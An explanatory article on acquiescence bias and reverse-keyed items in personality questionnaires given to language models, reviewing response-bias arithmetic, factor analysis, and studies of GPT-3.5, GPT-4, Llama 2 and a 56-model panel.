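# Acquiescence bias and reverse-keyed items in personality and value tests of language models

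## Reverse-keyed items and what response bias does to a score

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with the statements in a questionnaire regardless of their content. Someone who ticks "agree" beside both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" reveals little about how anxious they are, yet both answers count toward their score. Psychologists have studied the problem in people since the 1930s. Their main safeguard is the reverse-keyed item, a statement that lowers the score for the measured trait when the respondent agrees with it.

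The problem has returned with large language models. Researchers give these models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and read the scores as a description of the model's personality, values or appetite for risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that such profiles bear on how developers assess a model's safety and on whether a model can stand in for human participants in research. But a model that leans towards one end of the answer scale can produce such a profile without having the traits it describes.

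### From answers to a trait score

A rating-scale questionnaire consists of short statements, or items. The respondent rates each one, commonly from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as the midpoint. Items that measure the same trait form a scale, and the respondent's score on the trait is their average answer to those items.

Many of the questionnaires researchers give to language models measure the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for art and new ideas. Conscientiousness is the tendency to be orderly and finish what one starts. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness. Agreeableness is the tendency to trust and cooperate with other people. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel worry, anger and low mood. One widely used inventory, the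 IPIP-NEO-300, has 300 items, 60 for each trait.

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, since agreement counts towards the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always means more of the trait. On a 1 to 5 scale, the recoded answer is 6 minus the original, so a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2 and a 3 stays a 3. A nervous respondent who answers 5 to the first item and 1 to the second therefore scores 5 on both.

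If every item were forward-keyed, a respondent who agrees with everything would give the same answers as one who has the trait strongly. A pair of opposite items distinguishes the two. Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019), in *True or False?*, give the example of "Once I've started working on a task, nothing can distract me" and "I get distracted very easily". Someone who fully agrees with the first should fully disagree with the second. Reverse-keyed items also directly cover the low end of a trait, which forward-keyed items alone leave out.

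Researchers can write a reverse-keyed item by inserting a negation ("I do not fulfill tasks I commit to") or by using an opposite ("I have difficulties in fulfilling what I promised"). Primi and colleagues recommend opposites because negations may be harder to understand, and a respondent who overlooks the "not" gives the same pattern of answers as one who agrees with everything. However, disagreeing with an opposite may not amount to agreeing with the original item. *Acquiescence Bias*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the example of "I feel resilient" and "I give up easily". Some conflict between answers to regular and reverse-keyed items can therefore come from the wording.

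Because of these difficulties, some methodologists advise against using reverse-keyed items at all. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne concluded in 2013 that it is better to have all items in the same direction. Primi and colleagues disagree, arguing that removing reverse-keyed items often makes a questionnaire look more orderly, but the tendency to agree still affects the answers and the researcher can no longer detect it.

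### A model of the answer

Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, whatever the item says. It can run towards disagreement as well as agreement, and acquiescence is the variety that runs towards agreement. (Usage varies: Primi and colleagues count consistent nay-saying as acquiescence too.) Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum in which bias and trait are separate terms:

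answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true position, in the same units as the answer scale. The bias is a fixed amount the respondent adds to every answer, positive for yea-sayers and negative for nay-sayers. The noise is the variation specific to each answer, and it averages to about zero over many items.

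Averaging over the forward-keyed items, and separately over the reverse-keyed items before recoding, gives two expected values:

- forward mean = trait + bias
- raw reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

The bias has the same sign in both lines, but the trait has opposite signs. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias and leaves 2 × (trait − midpoint), so half the difference between the two means estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint. Adding the lines removes the trait and leaves 2 × midpoint + 2 × bias, so half the sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. If a respondent has a forward mean of 4.5 and a raw reverse mean of 2.5, half the difference is 1.0 and half the sum is 3.5. On a scale with midpoint 3, the estimated trait is 4.0 and the estimated bias is +0.5.

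The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that trait and bias are independent across respondents, and it leaves out any preference for extreme or middle answers and any difference between items in how readily respondents agree with them. It also ignores the limits of the scale. A respondent with a trait of 5 and a bias of +1 cannot answer 6, so their bias will look smaller than it is.

The psychology paper *A New Model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) proposes a different mechanism, in which a respondent either considers the item's content or, with some probability, skips it and simply agrees. Acquiescence then replaces some answers entirely, whereas in the additive model it shifts all of them by the same amount. The additive model treats yea-saying and nay-saying as two ends of one dimension, which suits language models because their bias runs in both directions.

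### Ten items, one answer

A language model that answers 4 to every item on a ten-item scale has a forward mean and a raw reverse mean of 4.0. Half the difference between these means is zero, which places the trait at the midpoint of 3. Half their sum is 4.0, and subtracting the midpoint gives a bias of +1.0. After recoding, the forward-keyed items still average 4.0 but the reverse-keyed items average 2.0, so the score depends on how many of each the scale contains. With seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-keyed ones, it is (7 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ 10, or 3.4.

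| Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Score | Error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The general rule follows from the response model. Recoding subtracts an answer from twice the midpoint, which turns the raw reverse mean into trait − bias. Call the share of reverse-keyed items p. The score is the weighted average of the two kinds of item:

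score = (1 − p) × (trait + bias) + p × (trait − bias) = trait + bias × (1 − 2p)

The error in the score is bias × (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items). It equals the whole bias when every item is forward-keyed and disappears when half of them are reverse-keyed. Some questionnaires are balanced for this reason. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that every scale in the inventory has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that a tendency to agree cancels out in the score.

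In most questionnaires, the share of reverse-keyed items differs from trait to trait, so giving every item the same answer produces an uneven profile. A model that always answers 4 would score 3.1 on the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, but 4.0 on any scale without reverse-keyed items. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the model has much more of the second trait.

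Cancelling the error does not make the answers informative. The model in the example scores 3.0 on the balanced scale, the same as a moderately anxious person who answers carefully. The bias estimate distinguishes them, since it is +1.0 for the model and about zero for the person. It would not distinguish that person from a respondent who answered 3 to every item, because both would score 3.0 with a bias estimate of about zero.

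### Consistency, factor loadings and comparison with people

The usual checks on a questionnaire depend on differences between respondents, so they cannot be run on a single set of answers from one model. To get varied answers, researchers can test many models and treat each as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues do. They can also give one model many persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a described person, such as a retired teacher who dislikes crowds. The differences are then between roles that one system plays rather than between systems in their default state, and the statistics partly reflect how the model interprets the descriptions. Meyer and colleagues prefer default behaviour because it is closest to how people use a deployed model, though they grant that what should count as an individual model is an open question.

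Cronbach's alpha is the standard measure of internal consistency, that is, of how far the items of a scale vary together after recoding. When respondents who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, alpha approaches 1. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A shared bias can produce a high alpha, which researchers commonly read as a sign that the items share a trait. Suppose respondents differ only in bias, not in the trait, and bias and noise contribute equally to the variance of each answer. Two items with the same keying then correlate at 0.5, and two items with opposite keying correlate at −0.5 after recoding. If the same respondents answer three different ten-item scales, alpha is 0.91 when all the items are forward-keyed, which most researchers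 would call excellent, and 0.26 when seven are forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed. A balanced scale has 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the average correlation is just below zero and alpha is −1.11.

Bias disturbs factor analysis for the same reason. Factor analysis is a way to explain the correlations among many items with a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors. A factor loading is the strength and sign of the relation between an item and a factor. If the researcher has not recoded the answers, "I worry about things" should load positively on neuroticism and "I keep my cool" negatively. A response bias pushes the answers to every item in the same direction. *Random intercept EFA of personality scales* (Aichholzer, 2014) represents this bias as an extra factor on which every item has a loading of exactly 1, whatever its keying.

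If the analyst leaves that extra factor out, the bias distorts the loadings on the other factors. Forward-keyed items can then load on one factor and reverse-keyed items on another, even when all of them measure a single trait. For example, in a 2008 study described by Primi and colleagues, Soto and colleagues could not recover the Big Five from the raw answers of ten-year-olds until they controlled for differences in acquiescence.

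Comparing a language model with people also requires measurement invariance. A test is invariant when its scores relate to the trait in the same way in both populations, so that equal scores mean equal amounts of the trait. Response bias breaks this condition. If a person and a model both stand at 3 on some trait, but the model has a bias of +1 and the person has none, the person will score 3 and the model 4 on a scale made up of forward-keyed items, a difference due only to bias. Aichholzer treats such a uniform shift as a violation of invariance among human respondents as well.

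### Acquiescence in people

The study of acquiescence began with school and college examinations. In 1942, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach observed that students differed in how often they answered "true" on true–false tests. In 1946 he described response sets more generally. The encyclopedia article *Response Sets* paraphrases his definition of a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. According to Messick's *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), early researchers thought acquiescence operated when respondents didn't know how to answer.

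Cronbach concluded that false statements should measure knowledge better than true ones, because a weak student who guesses tends to guess "true", and so gets the true statements right by luck and the false ones wrong. Primi and colleagues tested the equivalent claim for personality items on 12,987 pupils in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Scales with only reverse-keyed items predicted the pupils' results in language and mathematics almost twice as strongly as scales with only forward-keyed items. The gap narrowed once the researchers corrected for acquiescence, as we would expect if acquiescence had been weakening the forward-keyed scales.

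In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston took the idea beyond examinations. They divided people into yeasayers and naysayers and treated the tendency to agree as a personality variable. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's *Response Styles in Survey Research*, they found that it was associated with impulsiveness and extraversion. One objection to such findings is that the personality measures were themselves rating scales, and so could contain the same bias. In 1965 Leonard Rorer went further and called acquiescence a "myth". Bentler, Jackson and Messick published a rebuttal in 1971, and later studies found that a person's tendency to agree is fairly stable, in one case over four years. Plieninger and Heck describe the present view as a compromise, in which both content and acquiescence influence answers, but acquiescence has a smaller effect.

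Estimates of how much acquiescence contributes to differences in questionnaire answers depend on what counts toward the total variance. Aichholzer analysed two Big Five questionnaires in a sample of German adults and found that acquiescence accounted for 2.8% of the variance in answers to one and 7.5% in answers to the other. Earlier studies had put it at 3 to 4%. Meyer and colleagues found 9 to 16%, depending on the trait, in a sample of 20,993 people. Their figure is higher partly because their total excludes noise and includes only the variance due to bias and trait. Even then, the trait accounts for at least 84% of the systematic differences between people.

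## An early test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2: agreement with opposite statements and distorted factor loadings

By 2023, many researchers had given personality questionnaires to language models, and some had read consistent answers as evidence of a personality. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (preprint, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023; conference version, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such questionnaires work for language models. The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models replaced all three long ago, so the figures below are weak evidence about current systems. The study is still useful because it covers both effects of response bias described above, shifted scores and distorted factor loadings.

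### Agreement with opposite items

The first experiment used the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers, a short public questionnaire. The comparison group was 1,015,342 people who had filled it in online. The models received no persona, and each counted as a single respondent.

Sühr and colleagues recoded the reverse-keyed answers and calculated an index they call agree bias:

agree bias = mean of forward-keyed answers − mean of recoded reverse-keyed answers

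A respondent who answers opposite items consistently has an agree bias near zero. A respondent who answers 5 to every item has a forward mean of 5 and a recoded reverse mean of 1, so their agree bias is 4.

The index is twice the bias estimate from the previous section, because subtracting the recoded reverse mean (trait − bias) from the forward mean (trait + bias) leaves 2 × bias. The respondent who always answers 5 therefore has a bias of +2, the distance from the midpoint to the top of the scale.

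All three models tended to agree with items. The index was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, equivalent to biases of about +0.3 and +0.75. The average for people was close to zero. With a bias of +0.75, a model whose true extraversion is at the midpoint would score 3.75 on a scale of forward-keyed items and 2.25 on a scale of reverse-keyed ones. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a measure of "extraversion" that depends so strongly on keying is unlikely to predict anything beyond the questionnaire.

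They tested for significance by comparing each model's index with the distribution of human values. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not for GPT-4, they could reject the hypothesis that the index came from the human distribution (p < 0.005). GPT-4's index was higher than that of 89% of people, so roughly 110,000 people in the sample leaned towards agreement at least as strongly. The paper describes the models' agree bias as unusually high for humans, but the test supports this only for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

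Another weakness of the index is that it pools the items of all five traits. If one trait has mostly forward-keyed items and another mostly reverse-keyed ones, a respondent who is high on the first and low on the second will get a positive index even without acquiescence bias. Calculating the index separately for each trait would avoid this.

### How bias reorders the components

Acquiescence bias changes factor loadings only when some respondents lean further towards agreement than others. Adding 0.75 to every respondent's answers raises the averages but leaves the correlations between items, and therefore the loadings, unchanged.

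Call the variance of the trait across respondents T, the variance of the bias B and the variance of the noise N. Before recoding, the response model gives these covariances:

- two items with the same keying: T + B
- two items with opposite keying: B − T

Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds weighted sums of the items, called components, that capture as much of the variance as possible. If a scale has k items and balanced keying, two components are larger than the rest. One gives a weight of +1 to forward-keyed items and −1 to reverse-keyed items, so the bias cancels and the trait remains. Its size, or eigenvalue, is k × T + N. The other gives every item a weight of +1, so the trait cancels and the bias remains. Its size is k × B + N. The remaining components contain only noise, and each has size N. Analysts list components in order of size, so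 the first component reflects the trait if T is larger than B and the bias if B is larger.

An example test has ten items, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed. Each item has a total variance of 1, of which 0.55 is noise, so the covariances between items equal their correlations.

| Trait variance | Bias variance | Correlation, same keying | Correlation, opposite keying | Size of trait component | Size of bias component |
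|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 4.55 | 1.05 |
| 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 4.55 |

We can check the first row by hand. Each item has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.45 with the four other items that have the same keying and at −0.35 with the five that have the opposite keying. With weights that follow the keying, the negative correlations count as positive, and the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.55. With equal weights, it is 1 + 4 × 0.45 − 5 × 0.35 = 1.05.

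In this example, an item's loading on a component, ignoring its sign, is the square root of one tenth of the component's size. In the first row, "I worry about things" loads at +0.67 on the first component and "I keep my cool" at −0.67, as they should on a neuroticism scale. In the third row, both load at +0.67. An analyst who took that component for neuroticism would conclude that keeping one's cool is part of being neurotic. Recoding the answers beforehand does not solve the problem, because it reverses the signs of the loadings for half of the items but does not change the components' sizes or order.

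### One trait, two factors

Analysts usually rotate the components before interpreting them. Sühr and colleagues used varimax, which keeps the axes at right angles and turns them until the squared loadings on each axis are as unequal as possible. Ideally, each item then loads highly on one axis and near zero on the others.

In the middle row of the table, trait and bias are equally strong. Before rotation, every item has a loading of 0.53 in magnitude on both components, so all the squared loadings are 0.28. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a forward-keyed item loadings of (0.53 + 0.53) ÷ √2 = 0.75 on one axis and (0.53 − 0.53) ÷ √2 = 0 on the other. A reverse-keyed item has loadings of 0 and 0.75. The squared loadings on each axis are then 0.56 for five items and zero for the other five, which is as unequal as this rotation can make them.

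The result looks like two unrelated traits, one for worrying and one for staying calm, although the answers came from a single trait and a response bias. An analyst can't tell from the correlations alone which description is right, because opposite items correlate at zero in this row, as they would if they measured two independent traits. When trait and bias differ in strength, the items separate less cleanly. For example, if the analyst keeps two components in the first row, varimax gives each item a loading of 0.71 on one axis and −0.25 on the other.

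Human data contain the same ambiguity. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, which introduced the balanced questionnaire mentioned earlier, Christopher Soto and Oliver John compared two models of the answers within each trait. One had a trait factor and an acquiescence factor, and the other had separate but correlated factors for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Both fitted essentially equally well.

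A questionnaire that covers several traits also amplifies response bias relative to each trait, because the bias affects every item. The BFI-2 has 60 items, 12 for each trait. If the traits are uncorrelated, the bias component has size 60 × B + N and each trait component has size 12 × T + N, so the bias needs only a fifth of a trait's variance to produce a component of the same size. Soto and John found such a component in people. The raw answers of two samples, 1,000 internet users and 470 students, produced six components above the noise: the Big Five and one for acquiescence. The acquiescence component disappeared when they subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. It was weak enough that the Big Five still emerged clearly when they extracted only five components from the raw answers. A stronger bias could displace one of the traits from those five components.

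### The BFI-2 with a hundred personas

Sühr and colleagues needed variation between respondents for their second experiment. Without a persona, the GPT models gave identical answers to most items on every run, even when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers therefore used persona prompts with 100 short descriptions of fictional people from PersonaChat, a dialogue research dataset. One persona was a vegan who did yoga every day, meditated and worked in marketing.

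The models answered each item with a number on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". When a GPT model gave any other response, the researchers recorded a 3. In one condition, each item was presented in a new conversation. In another, the conversation also included all the earlier items and the model's answers to them. In a third, which used no personas, the researchers set the answer to the first item to one of the five options and had the model answer the remaining 59 in the same conversation. Each condition yielded 100 completed questionnaires per model, but the third provides the weakest evidence because its 100 questionnaires began from only five different starting answers.

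The researchers extracted five components from each set of answers and applied varimax rotation. If the BFI-2 worked as it does in people, the 12 items of each trait would load strongly on one component and weakly on the other four, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would have opposite signs. In Soto and John's internet sample, loadings averaged 0.61 in magnitude on the intended component and 0.10 on the others.

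No model reproduced this structure in any condition, though GPT-4 came closest. With personas, its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separated only partly, whether or not its earlier answers were in context. They separated even less without personas. GPT-3.5's loadings showed no sign of the five blocks. Llama 2's loadings were higher when its earlier answers were in context, and without personas its items formed only two components.

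The response model predicts that items will fail to separate by keying when the personas differ more in how readily they agree than in the traits. The loadings are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers did not estimate how much agree bias varied between personas. They measured it only in the first experiment, with a different questionnaire and without personas. Personas that hardly differed in the traits would also fail to produce five clear components.

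### Confirmatory fit and the human benchmark

Interpreting a chart of loadings takes judgement, so Sühr and colleagues also ran confirmatory factor analyses. In this method, the analyst specifies in advance which items load on which factor and measures how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. Two common measures of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), compare the model with a baseline in which no items are related, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, so lower is better. The researchers required at least 0.95 for CFI and TLI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA.

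The table gives the results for the persona conditions. The first figure in each pair is for models that could see their earlier answers, and the second is for models that received each item separately. The alphas and the results for one factor and three facets are averages over the five traits.

| | Alpha | One factor per trait: CFI | One factor per trait: RMSEA | Three facets per trait: CFI | All five traits together: CFI |
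|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

None of the language models met the cut-offs for good fit, and neither did the human respondents. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 and the human respondents had almost the same CFI (0.78 and 0.79) and the same RMSEA (0.13). Llama 2's RMSEA was 0.65, which is five times the human value and more than ten times the permitted maximum.

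The one-factor fit does not show whether the factor is a trait or a bias. The first and third rows of the ten-item example would fit a one-factor model equally well, because reversing the answers to five items turns one set of correlations into the other. Only the signs of the loadings distinguish the two rows. GPT-4's human-like fit could therefore reflect a human-like trait, a strong tendency to agree, or a mixture of the two.

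The other two comparisons with people are less fair than they look. Each BFI-2 trait has three facets, or narrower traits, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. Sühr and colleagues required the facets to be uncorrelated, while the human figure of 0.90 comes from Soto and John, who let them correlate. In Soto and John's internet sample, facets of the same trait correlate at 0.53 on average, so a factor model that rules this out would also fit human answers badly. GPT-4's fall from 0.78 to 0.55 may partly reflect this restriction. The human value for all five traits together, 0.71, comes from answers to the 50-item IPIP markers rather than to the BFI-2.

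### The acquiescence factor that did not converge

In human data, Soto and John improved the fit by adding an acquiescence factor to the three facets. The average CFI in their internet sample rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and the average RMSEA fell from 0.09 to 0.07. These values still narrowly miss the strict cut-offs but meet the looser ones that Soto and John used, 0.90 for CFI and 0.08 for RMSEA.

Sühr and colleagues tried to add an acquiescence factor for the language models as well, but the software found no solution for any model in any condition, so there were no fit indices to compare. Their correction differed from the one Soto and John used in people, so this failure does not show that the models' answers are too disordered for that correction. Soto and John fixed every item's loading on the acquiescence factor at 1, so the factor could represent only a uniform shift towards agreement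 or disagreement. Sühr and colleagues let the software estimate these loadings freely. Such a factor can take positive loadings on forward-keyed items and negative ones on reverse-keyed items, and so represent the trait instead of acquiescence. This was likely because the factor model did not allow the facets to correlate, which left only this factor to explain what items from different facets had in common.

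The freer version is also harder to estimate. For one trait, it requires 36 loadings and variances, compared with 28 parameters in Soto and John's version. Sühr and colleagues also had fewer questionnaires, with 100 per condition compared with 1,000 in Soto and John's larger sample. The failure to converge may therefore come from the specification and the small sample. We cannot infer from it whether acquiescence was present, or whether an acquiescence factor with fixed loadings could remove it.

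### High alpha without validity

The models looked much better on alpha than in the factor analyses. With personas, alpha ranged from 0.70, the conventional minimum, to 0.94, and both Llama 2 and GPT-4 exceeded the human value of 0.87 in at least one condition. Llama 2 had the highest alpha of all in the condition where its RMSEA was worst.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the trait the scale is meant to measure. Alpha estimates this share by assuming that all items reflect a single dimension equally strongly. McDonald's omega, which Sühr and colleagues also calculated, allows items to differ in their loadings and can separate a general factor from the facets, but it too requires a factor model that fits the answers. No such model fitted, so they concluded that neither coefficient was a meaningful measure of reliability.

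Sühr and colleagues do not state whether they recoded the answers to reverse-keyed items before calculating alpha. If they did not, a shared tendency to agree would be enough to explain the high alphas. In the third row of the ten-item example, where this bias dominates, alpha is 0.87 without recoding but only 0.05 with it. If they did recode, acquiescence alone cannot explain the high alphas, because the BFI-2 has balanced keying. Something in the content of the items must then have made the answers consistent.

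Their objection to alpha also applies to people, since the one-factor model does not fit human answers either. But the human scores have other support. Soto and John found that students' scores correlated at 0.80 on average with their scores eight weeks later, and at 0.56 with ratings by people who knew them. The language-model experiment has no equivalent of those ratings, which link the questionnaire to behaviour that someone else has observed.

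An earlier study of Google's PaLM models reported higher alphas than these on the IPIP-NEO-300. Sühr and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have been better at simulating a range of personalities, but they also point to the questionnaire's length. Length alone raises alpha considerably. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, alpha is 0.84 for the 12 items of a BFI-2 scale and 0.96 for the 60 items of an IPIP-NEO-300 scale.

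### Personas as a population

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 lacks measurement invariance between people and the three models. The standard test compares the two groups in stages, requiring equal loadings first, then equal intercepts (the expected answers at a given level of the trait), and then equal amounts of noise. They did not run this test, because it makes sense only if the factor model fits within each group. They based their conclusion on the absence of the five-factor structure in the models' answers. The agree bias from the first experiment points to a separate problem at the second stage, because a model that adds 0.75 to every answer would have different intercepts from people even if its loadings were identical.

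The personas complicate this conclusion. It is hard to tell from a description of someone's diet, hobbies and job whether they worry or keep their promises. If the descriptions barely differ in the traits, T is small, and even a modest variation in bias or noise will dominate the components. The Big Five structure in people comes from real differences between them, and a hundred brief descriptions may not contain comparable differences. Richer descriptions would help to separate the two explanations. So would a human benchmark of the same size, since loadings for 60 items are imprecise when estimated from 100 respondents. Repeated samples of 100 people from a larger human data set would show how often the five blocks look blurred because of the small sample alone.

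The researchers acknowledge that testing only three models is a further limitation. All three had been trained on human feedback, which the researchers mention as a possible source of the agree bias, and they had no models without this training for comparison. In later studies, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026, *Personality Without Persons?*) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models, and Meyer and colleagues tested 56 without personas.

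## Fifty-six models compared: trait differences against response bias

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, compared with Sühr and colleagues' three, so they did not need personas. They could ask whether some models are higher on a trait than others or only lean further towards one end of the answer scale.

### The models and the instruments

Forty-six of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numerical values learned in training. The researchers tried to include every model in this size range that was trained to follow instructions and available on Hugging Face, a public repository. The other ten models are proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one model each from Google and xAI. The researchers collected the proprietary models'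 answers in April and May 2026.

The models answered the IPIP-NEO-300 and a set of risk-preference measures that Renato Frey and colleagues had given to people in a 2017 study. The risk set contains 24 instruments, each measuring one trait or one facet of a trait. Twenty-one are questionnaire scales, on subjects such as impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, and three are choice tasks. The five personality scales bring the total to 29 instruments, and the share of reverse-keyed items in each ranges from none to half. The human data came from 20,993 people for the personality questionnaire and 1,507 for the risk set.

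Each item appeared in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), so the model always gave its most probable answer. Software restricted the open-weight models' output to the valid answer options. The proprietary models replied in ordinary text, from which the researchers extracted the answers.

### A correlation that separates trait from bias

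In the response model, differences in bias between respondents move the forward mean and the raw reverse mean in the same direction, while differences in the trait move them in opposite directions. As before, T is the variance of the trait across respondents and B the variance of the bias. If trait and bias are independent and the noise averages out, then:

- covariance of the two means = B − T
- variance of each mean = B + T
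- correlation between the two means = (B − T) ÷ (B + T)

Adding 1 to the correlation gives 2B ÷ (B + T). Half of that is the share of the systematic variance that comes from bias:

bias share = B ÷ (B + T) = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At zero, trait and bias contribute equally to the differences. The result does not depend on how many items are reverse-keyed, because the calculation averages forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately.

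Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for each of the Big Five:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

People who agree more strongly with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool", whereas models that agree more strongly with one also tend to agree more with the other. The correlations correspond to bias shares of 81–90% in the models, compared with 9–16% in people. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation.

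The human correlations are very precise, but those for the models are not. The models' 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from +0.42 to +0.75, which corresponds to a bias share of 71% to 88%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all 56 models as independent, although several are different sizes of the same model. Still, the intervals for models and people are far apart on every trait.

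If trait and bias were correlated, the covariance of the two means would still be B − T, so its sign would still show which variance is larger. But the formula would put the bias share too far from 50%. Leftover noise pulls the share towards 50%, but this effect is negligible with at least 24 items of each kind per trait.

### Constant responders and small models

Five open-weight models gave the same number for all 300 personality items. Three are small (1 to 3 billion parameters), but the other two have 8 and 30 billion. Each model's forward and raw reverse means are therefore identical, which raises the correlations. Without these five models, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, and the bias share for neuroticism drops from 84% to about 80%.

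Excluding them removes only the most extreme cases. A model that answers 4 to 290 items and 3 to the other ten remains in the analysis, though its answers are barely more informative. A stricter check would exclude any model that cannot reliably identify whether two statements contradict each other, since such a model cannot respond to the keying.

The result also depends on which models are in the panel. Half of them have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, and a rarely used model with 1 billion counts as much as GPT-5.4. Adding models with extreme leanings would raise B, and therefore the bias share, without changing any other model's answers. The 81–90% figure describes this panel of mostly open-weight models rather than the systems that most people use.

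### Size, proprietary models and newer releases

Meyer and colleagues compared the bias estimates of individual models to see whether more capable models are less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with this many models a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.29 to be significant, so the data are compatible with either no decline in bias as models get larger or a modest one.

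The proprietary models showed less bias than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their correlations between mean scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were weaker but still outside the negative range found in people. The researchers treat this result as descriptive because it is based on only ten models.

How these models compare with people depends on the human benchmark. The typical size of the bias in the proprietary models matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion, and was between one and two times the human median on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average human, whose answers are the mean of everyone's, and found the proprietary models more biased on all five traits. They argue that this comparison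 is fairer because averaging removes the noise in individual answers.

Averaging also removes real differences between people. If half of a population has a bias of +0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average human has no bias, although every individual does. A model with a bias of 0.3 would look worse than the average human while being no more biased than anyone in the population. The paper's claim that even the most capable models lie "outside the human range" is therefore too strong. A fairer approach would estimate how much noise contributes to each person's apparent bias and subtract it, while keeping the differences between people.

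All ten proprietary models now have newer competitors. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is the nearest test of recent releases. It compared 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item workplace survey. In five of ten product lines, the newest release resembled the human answers less than an earlier release, by more than resampling noise could explain. In no line was the newest release closer to the human answers by more than this noise.

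In this study, each model answered as 100 described employees, and the measure of resemblance combined several properties, such as the distribution of answers and the correlations between items, so it is not a replication of Meyer and colleagues' study. But it gives no reason to expect newer models to answer questionnaires more like people. It also illustrates the importance of recoding. Thirteen of the survey's items are reverse-keyed, and in an earlier version of the scoring, the researchers recoded the human answers to these items but not the models' answers. Correcting this, along with a separate error in the baselines' totals, changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

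### Consistency that depends on the keying

Meyer and colleagues then examined internal consistency across all 29 instruments. For each instrument, they recoded the answers and calculated the average correlation between pairs of items. Among the models, this average depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two across instruments. For people, the correlation was −0.41.

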